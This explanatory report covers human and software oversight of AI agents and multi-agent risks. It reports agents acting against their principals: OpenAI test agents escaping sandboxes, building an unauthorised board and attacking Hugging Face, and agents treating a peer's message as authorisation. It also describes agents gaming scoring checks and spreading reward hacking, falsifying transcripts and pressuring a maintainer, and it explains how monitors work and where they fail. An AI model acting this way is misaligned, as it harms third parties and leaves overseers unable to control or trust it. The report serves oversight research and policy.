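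Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work and intervening when needed. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action and should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

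Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit from such a rule. Its figures also do not show that interruptions keep an agent within its limits. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these may have stopped an action the user had not authorised, but Anthropic does not count such cases separately. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They mostly write software, which they can test by running it, while a lawyer has no equivalent test for a contract an agent has drafted.

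People were also less involved in harder tasks. In the data from customers' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones, and Anthropic regards both figures as upper bounds. Claude Code made up for some of this lower involvement by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. But this safeguard works only when the model recognises that it is uncertain.

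Some users switch off approval because the prompts are frequent and hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving a short command that starts a script also approves everything in the script. These reports cover only failures, so they do not show how often approval works.

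*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure rather than trust. An agent that learned from a user's past approvals could therefore give itself permissions the user never meant to grant.

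*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving permission in an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately, and a second had a model review the actions. The third wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

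The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but their rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than with separate approval and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The agent carried out 148 excessive actions in this group, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked.

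The group with four rules each had 35 members, who faced 245 excessive actions in total, and about 60% of those actions went through. The reported difference implies that roughly 40% went through even when people were asked to approve each action individually. The participants may have been less careful than real users because they had no money or messages of their own at stake, but 18 prompts is also far fewer than a coding agent can produce in a session.

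### Automation bias and the case against nominal oversight

Even fresh reviewers make mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people who work with automated systems follow incorrect advice and overlook problems the system doesn't flag. Researchers have observed this in aviation and medical diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians AI recommendations that were systematically biased. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the effect.

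However, people do not always defer to the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. It also describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make participants' decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them.

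The bias also depends on who is reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. An experienced insurance clerk may therefore be a better check on an agent than most of these experiments suggest. The studies concern advice rather than the approval of actions, but the two are similar, because an agent that asks for permission to book a particular hotel is in effect recommending it.

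Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm as well as fail. He cited evidence that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. The promise of oversight still makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. It also lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. If a benefits office bought an agent that wrongly rejected claims and had a clerk approve each rejection, the office and the vendor could both blame the clerk.

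Green would replace this with institutional oversight. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, the institution would have to justify and evaluate the system, and the decision to use it would need democratic review and approval. The argument is weaker for a traveller who approves a hotel payment, since the traveller chose the agent and bears the loss. It also does not apply where reviewers have been shown to catch mistakes. A regulator could ask a deployer to plant known mistakes among the requests and report how many the reviewers reject. If they rejected 9 out of 20, *c* would be about 45%, and the deployer could not present the approval step as a dependable safeguard.

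### Do written rules improve an agent's behaviour?

Written rules do not tire people, but a model may not follow the rules it is given. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested whether written governance rules improve an agent's results. They wrote a procedure of about 5,200 characters, including nine categories of decision that an agent must not make alone, and placed it before each task. The tasks came from a benchmark of 75 simulated healthcare cases, in which agents work through 20 applications and fixed checks determine whether they handled the case correctly. Johnson and Naimi ran the same models with and without the procedure, on 24 or 25 cases for each comparison in the table.

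| Model | Type of case | Passed without the procedure | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Asking an insurer to approve treatment in advance | 24% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reviewing requests on the insurer's behalf | 8% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Asking an insurer to approve treatment in advance | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asking an insurer to approve treatment in advance | 28% | 28% |
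| GPT-5.6 Sol | Managing a patient's care | 25% | 8% |

The same procedure helped some models but had no effect on others or made them worse. With it, Gemini scored higher on requests for treatment but 0.248 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it reviewed requests for the insurer. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6, scored 0.431 without the procedure and 0.393 with it. A single sentence telling it to check that every change had been saved raised its score to 0.590. Johnson and Naimi suspect that a long procedure takes up some of the limited capacity a model needs for the task. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there were so few cases and each was attempted only once.

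The procedure's wording also mattered. It told agents to drive each case to its correct final status, and one model kept submitting requests that it should have held back. Adding permission to override the software's recommendation made no difference. When Johnson and Naimi rewrote the passage to list refusing, gathering more information and escalating as equally valid outcomes, the model passed the case that had been hardest to fix with other changes. Telling an agent to finish a job can apparently make it less likely to follow an instruction to stop and ask.

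Johnson and Naimi's experiment measured whether agents succeeded at the task, not whether they obeyed limits. An agent could pass more cases while exceeding its authority just as often. The experiment also did not test human approval or rules enforced by software. Still, the results are a reason for regulators not to prescribe one set of instructions for every agent and assume it will affect them all in the same way.

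### Fewer approvals, audits and limits enforced by software

Reviewers have less to check if agents ask them only about actions that matter. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

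Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed approval, the company with 50 agents would have 16 requests an hour to review, which would take eight minutes. The share would probably be higher in the example, because all 2,000 actions are consequential, but even 5% would take one reviewer only 50 minutes of each hour.

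Someone still has to decide which actions belong in that group. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. It labeled 87 safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would at least give the user the relevant fact.

Companies can also let an agent act, then audit a random sample of its actions. If an auditor checks a share *q* of all actions and the agent breaks its limit *k* times, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. Checking 5% of actions would find a single violation only 5% of the time, but at least one of 60 violations about 95% of the time. Audits therefore suit repeated mistakes that the company can correct, but are little use against a single irreversible payment. Auditors must also be able to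 recognise a violation from the records, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Software can enforce a limit on every action without a person reviewing each one. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and allows a request, blocks it or refers it to the user. To apply a rule such as "never delete anything", the program has to identify the tools that delete things, and it used a language model to do this. On 100 previously unseen tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, the model's label for the main type of action matched the human reviewers' label in 90% of cases. If the model confidently mislabels a tool, the program could allow a forbidden action. A cap of 500 euros avoids this problem because the program only has to compare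 two numbers.

Even when software enforces a limit perfectly, the limit covers only what someone wrote into it. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents can respect their permissions and still exceed the scope of the task. For example, the travel agent could book a 490-euro room in Lisbon for the wrong week without triggering the cap. The traveller would probably notice the wrong dates on a payment screen, especially if it was the agent's only approval request that day.

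## Do limits on each agent also limit a group?

Even if software keeps every agent within its limits, a group of agents can still cause joint harm, which is harm from a combination of individually permitted actions. A company may have to limit what its agents do together as well as what each one does.

### A harmful combination of harmless actions

Suppose a company stores its customers' records in an encrypted file. Agent A is allowed to publish the file, and agent B is allowed to publish the key that unlocks it. A person needs both to read the records.

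| | B keeps the key private | B publishes the key |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the file private | No harm | No harm |
| A publishes the file | No harm | Anyone can read the records |

A limit on A can remove the bottom row, and a limit on B can remove the right-hand column. The company can prevent the harm by forbidding one agent to publish, but it then loses an action that is harmless by itself. To keep all three harmless cells, it needs a rule that neither agent may publish if the other already has, and a program that can observe both agents has to enforce it.

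More detailed limits on each agent would not solve the problem. If A's limits allow a set of actions *S* and B's limits allow a set *T*, the two agents can carry out every combination in *S* × *T*. No choice of *S* and *T* allows exactly the three harmless cells.

Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone. The proof requires only two abilities and a rule that having both makes the forbidden result possible. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that required several abilities at once. The tasks were ordinary, so the figure indicates how common such steps are, not how often they cause harm.

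Checking the agents' combined information can work when someone knows what to look for. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, divided protected records among several agents so that no agent's piece revealed the whole. For example, one agent might hold the digits 12 and another 34, and a third might join them into the access code 1234. Checking each piece separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking the pieces together let through none. The agents completed 459 of 480 authorised actions under either method.

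Zhang and colleagues had deliberately split the records to get past the separate checks, but when models wrote their own messages from the pieces they received, a forbidden record was recovered in only 3 of 60 cases. The combined check also had to recognise which record the pieces belonged to. When the researchers spread each record over as many agents as possible, the check failed to identify it in 19 of 168 cases and so did not block the action.

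### Budgets and channels

In the travel example, the main agent has a budget of 500 euros. Suppose it starts ten helpers and gives each of them the same budget. Every helper can keep to its limit while the group spends 5,000 euros. If each helper then started ten more with the same budget, those hundred agents could spend 50,000 euros. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to the principal, in this case the traveller, so that all the traveller's agents share the same 500 euros.

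Software can limit a group of agents by splitting one budget among them instead of giving each agent a copy. *Concordat* (2026) describes a programming framework that subtracts a helper's allowance from the budget of its parent, the agent that started it. In an early version, an agent could increase its own budget by giving a helper a negative allowance. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, also deducts whatever a helper spends from its parent's budget. AESP requires a person to sign each new helper's permissions and does not let a parent approve its helper's requests.

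Delays can still cause overspending. Suppose a helper with 190 euros for a flight does not reply in time, so the main agent takes back the money and gives it to another helper. If the first purchase then goes through, the traveller pays 380 euros for two flights. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses this kind of double spending and cites a collection of 63 budget overruns in working systems.

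A shared budget may also cover only one agent and its helpers. *FactGate* (2026) limits how much data such a group may see in total, but a second agent that the same person starts separately gets a new allowance. Similarly, a traveller who used two travel companies could end up with two budgets of 500 euros. One prepaid card would limit both companies' agents, because the card issuer keeps a single balance.

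The number of possible channels grows much faster than the number of agents. Among *n* agents there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

possible pairs. The main agent and its ten helpers form 55 pairs, while 1,200 agents form 719,400. Testing each of those pairs for one minute would take about 500 days, and would still miss any harm that requires three agents. There are about 287 million possible groups of three.

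A deployer can reduce the number of channels by making one agent a coordinator and letting the others communicate only through it. With 1,200 agents, that would leave 1,199 channels. The coordinator would then be a bottleneck, and a file that every agent can edit would let them all communicate without it. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin mentions another option, capping the size of the network, in its summary of a report on the risks of multi-agent systems. A network of 20 agents has only 190 possible pairs.

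### How groups of agents fail

An agent that receives a wrong answer from another agent may accept it and build on it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request without a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books business class from the wrong city. A form with required fields would have exposed the missing details.

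Later agents do not reliably correct the errors of earlier ones. Barrak studied a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result, and found that a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure. Reid and colleagues report that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Checks by other agents are less useful if all of them run on the same model. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, all three will miss a given error only 0.1% of the time. Three identical copies may overlook the same errors, which would leave the figure close to 10%. Different models often make the same mistakes too. Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Reid and colleagues recommend using a mix of models, but a company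 cannot choose the models that other companies' agents use.

Agents can also react to one another before a person can intervene. If an exchange takes two seconds and a supervisor needs ten minutes to respond, the agents can complete 300 exchanges first. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many customers' agents switch to the cheapest insurer at once. The insurer raises its price as demand rises, so the agents all move to the next one, which does the same. No agent has exceeded its limits, but the market becomes unstable, as the stock market did when trading algorithms contributed to the flash crash of 2010. The marketplace could slow the switching by requiring a delay before each purchase.

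People may also be unable to read what agents send one another. Agents that work together for a long time may develop abbreviations that save time but mean nothing to a human reviewer. They may also hide messages in ordinary text. Gilbert + Tobin report a study in which GPT-4, a much older model, did this without detection 26% of the time. A deployer can require a plain-language explanation with every message, but the explanation may not match what the agents are doing. Rewording messages before delivery removes many hidden signals, but not all.

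Agents may serve people who want different things. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can create coordination problems and lead to worse results for the group. If a thousand travellers' agents each held ten refundable rooms in Lisbon until the last day, they would take up 10,000 rooms for 1,000 guests, harming both other travellers and the hotels.

Sellers' agents can harm customers without exchanging messages. If each agent observes that its rivals match every price cut, it may learn to stop cutting prices. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. These algorithms were not language-model agents, but the result shows why banning communication between agents might not stop them from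 coordinating prices.

### A simulated bank with no local violations

The Santander AI Lab, part of a Spanish banking group, has simulated how a lender could pass every local check and still treat two groups of applicants very differently. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes the simulation, which modelled 200 programs that assess credit applications. The two groups were equally creditworthy, but members of one had little credit history ("thin files"), which made them harder to assess.

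Leaving out random error, each program calculated a cautious score:

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty,

where λ is how heavily the program penalises uncertainty. The uncertainty was 0.30 for applicants with a long credit history and 0.65 for those with thin files. If λ is 0.3 and both applicants have a true creditworthiness of 0.5, their scores are 0.41 and 0.305. A program with a pass mark of 0.35 would approve the first and reject the second.

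The local check tested only whether a program treated applicants with the same score alike, and every program passed on every decision. Over 400 steps, the programs responded to a shared signal about the bank's losses by penalising uncertainty more heavily, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. The researchers had set a limit of 5 points for the whole population.

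A later run of the simulation included a monitor that measured the gap across all 200 programs. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the programs and applied a correction that grew with the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

The result depends heavily on how the simulation was set up. The programs followed simple formulas, and the researchers built the programs' growing caution into the simulation. The monitor could measure the gap directly, and the simulation did not estimate what its interventions would cost the bank. The case also differs from the file and key case because each program's formula put thin-file applicants at a disadvantage. The bank could have noticed this by comparing approval rates for each program, so the problem was partly the choice of local check. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation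 mainly demonstrates the effects of a shared signal and unequal data, and they do not present it as an estimate of real lending.

A second simulation tested whether a monitor could give early warning by comparing the population's mix of decisions with the expected mix. This monitor raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for one that counted only prohibited decisions. However, the researchers had designed the scenario so that unusual patterns appeared first among permitted decisions.

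### Who can govern a group of agents?

The simulated bank could monitor and correct all its programs because it controlled them. Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three governance tiers by how much governance the agents share.

| Governance tier | In the travel example | Who can act | Where an organisation's reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | The travel company runs the main agent and its helpers | The travel company | At the first agent it does not govern, such as the hotel's |
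| Federated: several organisations follow an agreed framework | The travel company and the hotels use one booking platform | Each organisation for its own agents; the platform, or the members together, for dealings between them | At its own agents and records; it cannot inspect a hotel's agent or reverse a completed deal alone |
| Open: the agents have no common governance | The travel agent finds an unknown hotel's agent on the web | Each organisation for its own agents; groups that adopt voluntary standards for their members | At its own agents; neither it nor any central body can make the others follow its rules |

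The tier depends on where an organisation uses its agents, not on how capable they are. It can also change without anyone planning it, for example when a hotel's customer sends an agent. The framework leaves out dealings between two consumers' personal agents, because Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents.

Four governance practices become harder when agents interact, and harder still when the agents belong to different organisations. The first is attribution, which means tracing an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it. In the example of the file and key, a complete log would identify both agents but would not show that either had broken a rule. If the agents belonged to different companies, an investigator would also have to combine two sets of records. In an open environment, the investigator might be unable to identify one of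 the principals.

Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts with its principal's permission. An agent that is not allowed to make payments may ask another agent to pay, and the second agent may assume the request is legitimate. Permissions can also change during a task. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who lowers an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it agrees to a price above the new limit. Within one company, software can check permissions before every important action, but once another company has accepted the deal, the buyer may need the marketplace's dispute process to undo it.

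Human oversight is harder with a group of agents because there are more actions to review and the reasons for a decision may be spread across several agents' logs. A hotel can read its own agent's log without learning that every other hotel's agent has raised prices too. The booking platform could see that pattern if it monitored all the agents, but no one has a similar view of an open environment.

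Evaluation has to cover the whole group, since agents that pass their own tests may still fail when they interact. One company can test all its agents together repeatedly in a sandbox, although the number of possible situations grows quickly with each added agent. On a shared platform, companies need joint tests because none of them can copy the others' agents. In an open environment, the other agents are unknown and keep changing, so even a good test soon becomes outdated.

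An organisation that enters an open environment can limit its exposure by giving its agent a narrow task and few tools, and by treating every other agent as untrustworthy. If it wants a more flexible agent, it can adopt voluntary standards for identifying and checking other agents, but Reid and colleagues consider the infrastructure for this largely immature.

### The comparison with human organisations

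A sceptic could reply that none of this is new. Companies have always employed people who make mistakes, misunderstand one another and pursue their own interests, and have responded by limiting each employee's permissions, keeping records and checking suppliers. Reid and colleagues agree that organisations can extend many of these practices to agents.

The comparison also works between organisations. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a shared framework. Monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations can preserve a shared resource such as a fishery. A booking platform could use similar measures to stop agents from reserving rooms they do not need.

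These examples do not show that limits on individuals are enough. Many companies require one employee to request a large payment and another to approve it. Like the rule against publishing both the file and the key, this rule applies to a combination of actions. Experience with human organisations therefore supports setting limits on groups of agents as well as on each agent.

The comparison is weaker where those practices rely on traits that people have and agents may lack. An approval rule works best when the two employees judge independently, but two copies of a model may make the same mistake. Managers can often interrupt a dispute between people before it spreads, but agents may exchange hundreds of messages before anyone can step in. Agents' messages may also become unreadable to people, unlike most records that employees leave.

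The threat of dismissal or a fine does not deter an agent as it would an employee. A company can still switch the agent off, and a court can penalise its principal, which gives the principal a reason to set better limits. These measures work well when one company runs every agent, but poorly in an open environment, where an agent may have no identifiable principal or may return under a new identity.

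## What have agents done when they could communicate?

The most thoroughly documented case of agents working together against their instructions took place inside one company, even though a company that runs all the agents should be best placed to control them, because it can read all the records and switch everything off. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing set up a message board without permission, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own.

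OpenAI ran the agents without several of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. Controlled experiments, some on models that anyone can use, give a better idea of how communication affects agents in more ordinary conditions.

### The Hugging Face incident

To decide what safeguards its models needed, OpenAI was measuring how well they could break into software. In each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and the instructions rule out other methods. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, intending to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. But all the sandboxes used the same internal service to install software, and the agents found ways to leave messages there.

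The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | |
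| Late May | An agent reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to the shared service | |
| 4–8 July | Heavy use by agents caused an outage | OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the service, which erased the board; it approved new tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board | |
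| 10 July | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them | |
| 11 July | Agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and most of the board joined the attack | |
| 12–13 July | Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish | Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
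| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack the next day and announce this on 21 July |

The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

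Most of these agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without using the specified flaw. They could have submitted those answers and passed. However, some agents had read a research paper about ExploitGym that described a second check, on how an agent had obtained its answer, and they reasoned as though OpenAI used it. OpenAI did not use this check, but until the attack began, most of the activity on the board went into finding a way around it.

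The agents targeted Hugging Face because they reasoned that data stored there might reveal how the scoring worked. METR concluded from the agents' transcripts that this was probably a stronger motive than stealing test solutions, the goal described in an early report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents obtained some private data and passwords, and some copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

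### How the agents worked together

The agents divided up the work. One of them started several projects and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. A lone agent could not have run some of these experiments, because it would have stopped before it could see the result.

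METR thinks the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent could not have reached, even over a long run. But METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when none of them replied. The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring during the period METR studied.

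After one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack soon rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many had noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. This is the authorisation problem that Reid and colleagues describe.

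Other agents refused to take part. Some read the board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning and left. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to request access and asked whether this was ethical, another rejected the idea. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals did not stop the attack, because the remaining agents could continue without the ones that refused.

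The agents took many actions that their instructions did not permit, so the incident was not joint harm in the strict sense. If each agent had kept to its task and its sandbox, the attack would not have happened. Communication made each violation more damaging. When one agent found a password, hundreds could use it, and a stuck agent could continue where another had left off.

### What people knew and what the safeguards would have caught

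Nearly eight weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the alert on 19 July. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a security fault, repaired it and allowed the tests to resume. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack.

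OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, having improved its monitoring after studying the incident. It also found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they used ChatGPT's instructions and harness.

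Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a group this size. If 700 agents would otherwise have attacked, seven might still do so, and any one of them could post a working method for the others. But the test conditions make it hard to estimate the risk from agents in ordinary use, because few companies run tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, many of them impossible, with the usual safeguards switched off.

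One cause of the unauthorised communication could carry over more easily. OpenAI trains some agents to work together and believes the communication began when agents applied this training in settings where they were supposed to work alone. Companies want agents that cooperate, so they are unlikely to stop this kind of training.

### What outside investigators could see

Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and interviewed nine of the company's researchers. They believe they had data on slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

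OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR's analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's technical report is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the investigators had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent another incident.

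The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and METR could not rule out that the agents had been deliberately misleading. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only obvious tests of this kind, but noted that subtler changes would have been harder to detect. An investigator therefore needs at least one set of records that the agents cannot alter.

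METR investigated by invitation. It took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation. But it acknowledged that the need to keep companies willing to invite outsiders had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A regulator with a legal right to the records would not depend on the company's goodwill in the same way.

### What OpenAI changed

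OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also began to isolate risky tests more strictly and restrict their internet access.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Agents could exchange about 200 messages in that time at the pace of the new board's first three hours. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

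OpenAI is also changing its training so that models earn credit for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. It is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. These changes address two causes of the incident, but OpenAI had not yet published evidence that the changes work in large groups of agents.

### Other incidents during tests

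The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller case of coordination on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise. Later agents found these messages and used the accounts that agent had left behind.

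AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that block hacking, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The agents coordinated through a public website and did not need a private channel.

Models that three other companies were testing also entered real systems in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Google and Meta confirmed similar cases, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) and CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Coordination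 does not seem to have mattered in these cases. Anthropic attributed its four cases to models discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, which a single agent can do.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson names three prominent incidents that involved groups of agents: the attack on Hugging Face, the pressure on the software maintainer, and a campaign that a hacking group divided among several agents to get past safeguards. Only the hacking campaign did not begin as a test. Unlike the other two, it was also directed by people, so it shows how a group of agents can help someone evade limits rather than how agents come to break them unprompted.

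### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how one agent's misconduct affects others. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and recorded his plans for each in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault.

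When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file that contained their teammates' work and showed which programs the automatic check had accepted. Among agents that saw that the check had accepted a cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding one accepted cheat to the file raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

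Luna's starting rate was high because its instructions included a sentence explaining that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Even agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they saw this sentence. A deployer could therefore encourage cheating without meaning to, by describing how it checks the work.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the finding that they copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. A cheat may also show agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats too. If the second explanation is right, a company should remove rejected cheats from the file, but Vaid did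 not test this.

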